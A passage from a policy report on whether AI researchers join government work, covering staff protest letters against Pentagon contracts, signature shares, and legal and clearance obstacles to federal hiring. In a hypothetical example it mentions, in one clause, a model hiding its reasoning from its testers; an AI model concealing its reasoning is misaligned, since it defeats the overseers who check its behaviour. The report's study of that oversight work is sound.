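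A researcher can worry about catastrophe and still object to military work. Turner notes that Hinton, decades before he left Google, had left the United States partly because he disapproved of military funding for AI. He is convinced of the danger, but an offer of defence money would be the wrong way to recruit him. Liguori thinks that attention to "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now, so a recruiter who opened with the threat of rogue AI might put her off.

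### Appeals for governments to act

Researchers who resist one government contract may still want governments to do more. The best-known appeal is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" and comparing that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

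The sentence's framing is civilisational. It mentions no country, adversary or technological lead, and it compares AI with two dangers that cross borders. It leaves open who should act and how. Someone who wanted an international treaty could sign it, and so could someone who wanted an American national project or only more research grants. This vagueness helps to explain why so many prominent people signed, and it makes their signatures poor evidence of support for any particular programme.

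*Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,100 signatories when it appeared in July 2026, also appeals for government action. It concerns the speed of development, so promising to beat China would probably be a poor way to recruit its signatories.

The employees' letters use several framings. The April letter to Pichai was about a particular contract but used civilisational language, saying that the employees wanted "to see AI benefit humanity". The Maven letter was mostly about what kind of company Google should be. "We Will Not Be Divided" concerned limits on the American government's power, and much of its force came from solidarity between competitors. Of these texts, the court brief appealed most clearly to American interests, and its signatories were trying to persuade an American court.

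This pattern suggests that researchers rarely use the national-security framing when they are free to choose their own. They may have wanted to avoid taking sides, since many of them work outside the United States, or they may think the framing is untrue. The pattern does not prove that civilisational appeals recruit better, because people choose words to suit their audience.

Signing an appeal to governments is also easier than signing a protest against one's employer. The chief executives themselves signed the 2023 statement, so employees who signed it risked nothing at work. None of the documents committed the signatories to doing the work they wanted governments to take on.

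### How many signed, and what silence can mean

The shares below use the best available staff totals. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported that the 200 signatories in 2024 made up about 5 per cent of DeepMind's staff. Axios reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI had fewer than 10,000.

| Letter | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---:|---:|
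| Maven, April 2018 | 3,100 | just under 5% of Google |
| Maven, later total | over 4,000 | about 6% of Google |
| DeepMind, May 2024 | nearly 200 | about 5% of DeepMind |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 28 February 2026 | 573 | about 0.3% of Alphabet |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 28 February 2026 | 93 | at least 0.9% of OpenAI |
| Google, on classified work, April 2026 | about 600 | about 0.3% of Alphabet |
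| Google, on classified work, early May 2026 | about 1,000 | about 0.5% of Alphabet |

The fall at Google from about 6 per cent to 0.5 per cent is too large to be explained by imprecise staff figures. But Alphabet's total includes salespeople, lawyers and people who work on self-driving cars, few of whom had any connection with Gemini. The share could be many times higher among people who do AI research. If DeepMind still had the roughly 4,000 staff implied by the 2024 figures, the 250 signatures on the petition to Dean would be equal to about 6 per cent of its staff. The true share was probably lower, since some of the signatories worked in Google's research division and DeepMind may have grown.

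Only Google and OpenAI employees could sign "We Will Not Be Divided", so the absence of Anthropic's staff doesn't show whether they agreed with it. Anthropic had 5,300 employees by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), and its management was already refusing what the letter's signatories wanted refused. Some employees may have joined Anthropic for that reason, and a count of protesters leaves out people who avoided a conflict by choosing a different employer.

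Some Google and OpenAI employees who said nothing will have supported the contracts, and they had little reason to write a letter because management had already taken their side. Others did not know there was anything to sign. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff were unaware of the Pentagon deal, which Google never clearly announced, and that some had not heard of the April letter.

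Others kept quiet out of fear. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation and felt watched. Google denies this and says it has strict policies against retaliation. But about half of the first 450 signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" withheld their names from the public, although the organisers had checked their identities. The letter might have drawn half as many signatures if it had required public names, even with no difference in people's opinions.

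The letter's rapid growth is another reason not to read the count as a poll. The total more than tripled in two days, from about 200 to 666, and opinion at the two companies is unlikely to have changed that fast. More people heard about the letter, and each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign.

The totals give little information about the views of people who did not sign. Suppose 250 of DeepMind's 4,000 staff sign a petition. If everyone who agrees with it has signed, 6 per cent of the staff agree. If only one in ten of those who agree has signed, 2,500 people agree, or 63 per cent.

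Organisations can also stay silent for their own reasons. Turner says that at a February conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris, nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour of a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business. The association promised to poll its members, then told him it could not act before the Pentagon's deadline. It never held the poll or published a statement. Anyone relying on the public record would have counted several hundred AI professionals as having no view.

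In the 2019 survey of researchers by Zhang and colleagues, 45 per cent of those asked about autonomous weapons said they would sign a petition if their organisation took up such work, and 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. At a laboratory of 4,000 people, that would be 1,800 people signing and 1,240 resigning or threatening to. By comparison, about 250 people across DeepMind and the research division signed the petition to Dean, and the press has named only a few DeepMind researchers who left over the contract.

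The comparison is unfair in several ways. Google agreed to supply a general-purpose model, which is very different from announcing a weapon. Most of the survey's respondents were academics, and nobody knows how many employees privately threatened to resign or gave another reason when they left. Even so, the gap between saying one would resign on principle and doing it is very large, and recruiters should expect a similar gap when researchers say in a survey that they would leave a job to serve their country.

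## Recruitment into government: rules, offers and who has joined

Hiring rules account for some of the gap between what researchers say and what they do. An alignment researcher can sincerely want a government job and impress the people hiring, but never start because her shares in a company create a conflict of interest or she lacks the required citizenship.

The Institute for Law & AI examined these obstacles in its November 2025 report on surge capacity. It interviewed current and former US officials who work on AI and national security, consulted outside experts, and searched public documents. It then compared the legal routes into short-term federal service by who qualifies, how long hiring takes, who pays, and which tasks the rules allow. The institute assumed that pay and research freedom are part of why AI specialists stay out of government but did not investigate their reasons, so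 the report provides good evidence about the rules but little about motives.

### Where the expertise is

Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of people to work on alignment, safety and security, according to the Institute. CAISI, which one interviewee called the government's leading group for assessing AI, had just over 20 staff. Nobody in government keeps a full list of AI security specialists with clearances, and agencies often don't know what skills other agencies have.

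The Institute also looked at four smaller pools:

- Research centres that work mainly for the government, such as RAND and MITRE, already employ many people with clearances. They are the easiest to call on but have too few specialists.
- Universities have doctoral students who own no company shares. Many are foreign, and few have worked in an emergency.
- Non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR attract people who care about the public interest and expect lower pay, but they are small.
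- Some independent researchers have only a bachelor's degree, so hiring filters that look for advanced degrees may reject them.

The Institute mapped only US citizens, because classified work usually requires citizenship. That leaves out much of the field. The Institute cites a White House figure that non-citizens earned 59 per cent of AI-related doctorates from American institutions in 2022.

### Months of waiting

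The Institute reports that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, but this figure is less certain than it seems. It comes from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve the civil service, which gave it for secondments and thought one other fast route probably took about as long. In its own comparison, the Institute gives "weeks or months" for that other route and suggests that agencies could sometimes appoint outside consultants sooner.

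Clearances add to the delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take six months to over a year. If the investigation began only after a six-month hiring process, an applicant could wait a year and a half.

Past drug use can disqualify people or discourage them from applying, and the Institute expects this to matter most in Silicon Valley. Hiring records don't include people who read the questionnaire and decide not to apply.

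The Institute was considering crises, when a wait of several months would be too long. For a permanent job on a testing team, the same wait is a nuisance, and many such jobs don't need a high clearance. Pay is a bigger problem for permanent staff, who would earn a government salary for years. Leading researchers at frontier companies can earn millions of dollars a year, while federal salaries don't go above six figures.

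### Shares and employers

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or options. A government tester who holds $2 million of shares in one company has a financial reason to judge that company's models leniently and its rivals' models harshly. The Institute accepts that conflict-of-interest rules are vital but doubts that many people would sell their shares to serve for a few weeks.

Shares in a private company can be hard to sell. This may be changing for some researchers, since Anthropic was due to go public in late 2026, on the day Zvi published *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter. A listing makes shares easier to sell, but a researcher who expects the price to keep rising would still see selling as a large sacrifice.

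Some restrictions continue after a person leaves government. A company that loses a researcher to government for several months may be unable to use her advice, once she returns, on matters she handled as an official, even though she now knows that subject best.

Employers may also refuse to release their staff. The government wants cheap help and control over the work, while companies want to keep their experts, especially in a crisis. If hackers stole a company's model weights, the company and the government would both need its security researchers at the same time. Either side can end a secondment agreement at any time, so an employer might not keep a promise it made before a crisis. One expert told the Institute that academics sometimes struggle to persuade their universities to release them even in ordinary times with plenty of notice. None of the surveys of researchers measures whether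 employers would release them.

### One researcher with two passports

Nadia, a hypothetical researcher, works on alignment at a for-profit AI company. She earns $500,000 a year, owns $2 million of the company's shares and has no security clearance. CAISI wants her for three months to work out why a model is hiding its reasoning, and she wants to go.

| Route | If Nadia is a US citizen | If she is not |
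|---|---|---|
| Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Closed while she works for a company | Also closed |
| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Open, if CAISI's regular staff don't do the same work | Uncertain, and no classified work |
| Schedule A appointment for a "critical hiring need" | Open for at most 60 days in 12 months | Only if another rule, for posts with no qualified citizen, applies; no classified work |
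| Government contract | Open, with looser conflict rules | Perhaps, for unclassified work |

Secondment would suit Nadia best because her employer could keep paying her, but the law allows it only from universities, non-profits and similar bodies. She could resign and join a non-profit, which could lend her to the government after 90 days. If she needed a visa, a small non-profit might be unable to sponsor one.

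As an expert or consultant, she could waive her government pay and keep drawing her company salary. Otherwise she would earn at most roughly $41,000 for the three months (the equivalent of about $163,000 a year), compared with $125,000 from her company. The bigger difficulty is that consultants are not allowed to do the work of regular employees or fill in during staff shortages. CAISI's staff already test models, so its lawyers might narrow the job or reject it.

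Schedule A is a group of exceptions to normal competitive hiring. The exception for critical needs would let Nadia do the same work as regular staff, but the government would have to pay her, and she would leave a month before the project ended. Other Schedule A exceptions allow longer service, including one that allows up to four years for exchange programmes with industry, though an agency would have to set up the programme first.

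Her shares are a problem in both kinds of appointment. If the model came from her own company, she would probably have to sell them or stay away from the problem CAISI wanted her to solve. The government could designate her a Special Government Employee, a status for people who serve for limited periods. This would loosen the conflict-of-interest rules but not remove them. A contract might avoid more of the restrictions, because the rules apply differently to contractors.

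If the work were classified, Nadia would also have to wait for her clearance if she were a citizen, and could not do the work by any of these routes if she were not. Neither a patriotic nor a civilisational appeal would change any entry in the table.

### Reserves, retainers and a larger centre

The Institute's most ambitious remedy is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear members in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods in a crisis. Members would have pay and job protection like those of military reservists. This would avoid the delay for citizens such as Nadia if they joined before a crisis, but her company would still have to manage without her while she served.

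The Institute suggests housing the corps in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. The choice could affect who joins, since the AI professionals CSET surveyed had a more favorable view of NIST than of Homeland Security.

A cheaper option is to keep experts on retainer. Agencies would identify which current contractors have the right expertise, write crisis clauses into future contracts and pay specialists to be on call. They could also sign framework contracts with several firms, then request security-cleared staff as needed. Such contracts take a long time to arrange, so this option also has to be prepared in advance.

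The Institute also wants Congress to create a hiring route for AI security specialists or to allow secondments from for-profit companies. Secondments would help Nadia most and cost the government least, since her company could keep paying her. But company employees would then work inside the agency that tests their employer's models, and the Institute says this would need safeguards against undue influence. To speed up clearances, the Institute recommends hiring more investigators, granting more interim clearances and asking about a shorter period of past drug use.

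All this is designed for emergencies. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a fellow on one of its policy programmes, proposes permanently expanding CAISI into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff and a yearly budget of $67 million to $155 million, compared with $10 million in mid-2025. Setting it up would cost a further $155 million to $275 million, partly for a computing centre secure enough to hold companies' model weights.

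CAISI+ would offer higher pay scales and retention bonuses, and it could hire outside the normal process. Its director could warn the president directly of an imminent danger. Some safety researchers might value that influence and the chance to study the inside of the most advanced models more than the bonuses. But the memo's aim is to recruit "exceptional American talent" so that AI standards reflect American values. The proposal would not help Nadia if she were not a citizen.

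### Who has joined

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire from leading laboratories. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI to senior posts, and has built a technical staff of more than 100. It has typically advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for a frontier AI company. Recruits from such companies have therefore probably taken large pay cuts, but we can't infer from this how many of their colleagues would do the same.

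The Federation of American Scientists estimated that in mid-2025 CAISI's budget was about a tenth of its British counterpart's. CAISI could not have hired 100 specialists on that budget, however many applied, so its smaller staff doesn't prove that Americans are less willing to join.

CAISI's changes of leader are just as hard to interpret. Collin Burns agreed to run the centre in 2026 but lost the job after the White House realised he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him in April and left in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

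Burns's removal matters more for recruitment. He had the laboratory experience that proposals for a stronger CAISI call for, and he lost the post because of it. Other researchers from Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the government doesn't want them, despite its job adverts.

Two broader American schemes have little to do with frontier safety. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, aims to place about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years. Many would build or modernise government software. In June 2025 the army created Detachment 201 and commissioned four technology executives as part-time reserve officers: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They kept their civilian careers, much as members of an AI reserve corps would. But they were senior executives who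 volunteered to advise the army, so their decision is poor evidence of how a young alignment researcher would respond.

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, requires much less of people, since a university researcher can accept a grant without joining the civil service. It is an international fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with grants of up to £1 million and occasionally more. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The institute has "security" in its name, but the fund's website mostly frames alignment in civilisational terms, calling it "a critical generational challenge" and a "shared international priority" and mentioning benefits to humanity. The grants also pay for work that many applicants presumably wanted to do already.

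### Applications, acceptances and departures

The Federation of American Scientists received 3,700 applications for its 2026 AI safety fellowship, according to an unconfirmed figure. If this is right, it suggests a great deal of interest in AI safety policy. But not all the applicants were AI researchers, and many could have applied without planning to leave their jobs, since the programme behind the CAISI+ memo was part-time and lasted six months.

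Accepting an offer is stronger evidence of willingness, because the person already knows the salary, the location and the rules on owning shares and publishing research. But offers only go to people the employer has chosen. Departures are hard to interpret, because people may leave out of disappointment, be dismissed or reach the end of a fixed term. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and the Institute for Law & AI reports that some later resigned or took the Trump administration's offer of paid departure. Outsiders can't tell which of them disliked the work and which feared for their jobs.

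None of these records can isolate the effect of a framing, partly because the number of vacancies limits how many people are hired. Suppose 100 researchers would be willing to join after seeing a national-security advert, and 150 after seeing a civilisational one. If 40 per cent of each group could pass the citizenship, clearance and conflict-of-interest rules, the team could choose from 40 people or from 60. With 20 vacancies, it would hire 20 either way, so the staff numbers would not show the difference in willingness.

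Comparing UK AISI with CAISI doesn't show whether the way they describe their work affects recruitment either, because they also differ in pay, budget, nationality rules and political leadership. UK AISI could learn more by comparing the applications it received for similar posts before and after February 2025, when it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name but remained the same employer. Even then, a rise might be due to higher salaries, layoffs at technology companies or alarming news about AI.

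### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest federal body for AI, the Super Intelligence Force, has not acted as a recruiter so far. It has no legal authority of its own, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its 120-day period ends on 1 February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reported that officials could then extend its work or move its functions to a permanent agency.

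Press accounts of the Super Intelligence Force's charter list topics for it to study, including bank failures, biological threats and whether AI companies should have to report security breaches (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*), but don't mention hiring researchers. The Justice Department announced a related task force on 5 November, but it coordinates law enforcement and draws its members from the department's existing branches, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

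The task force could still create a need for researchers. Scott Kupor, one of its three vice-chairs, said the government would not "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could do much of the checking and that officials could verify the results. Verifying them would require some officials who know how to test a frontier model. Another vice-chair, Emil Michael, was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk in November, so applicants from that company might expect the same treatment as Burns.

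Kupor is unusually well placed to hire them. He runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, and has led Tech Force, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*. His office can create new Schedule A exceptions without asking Congress, so it could open a faster hiring route for AI security specialists, including those at for-profit companies, before the task force delivers its report.
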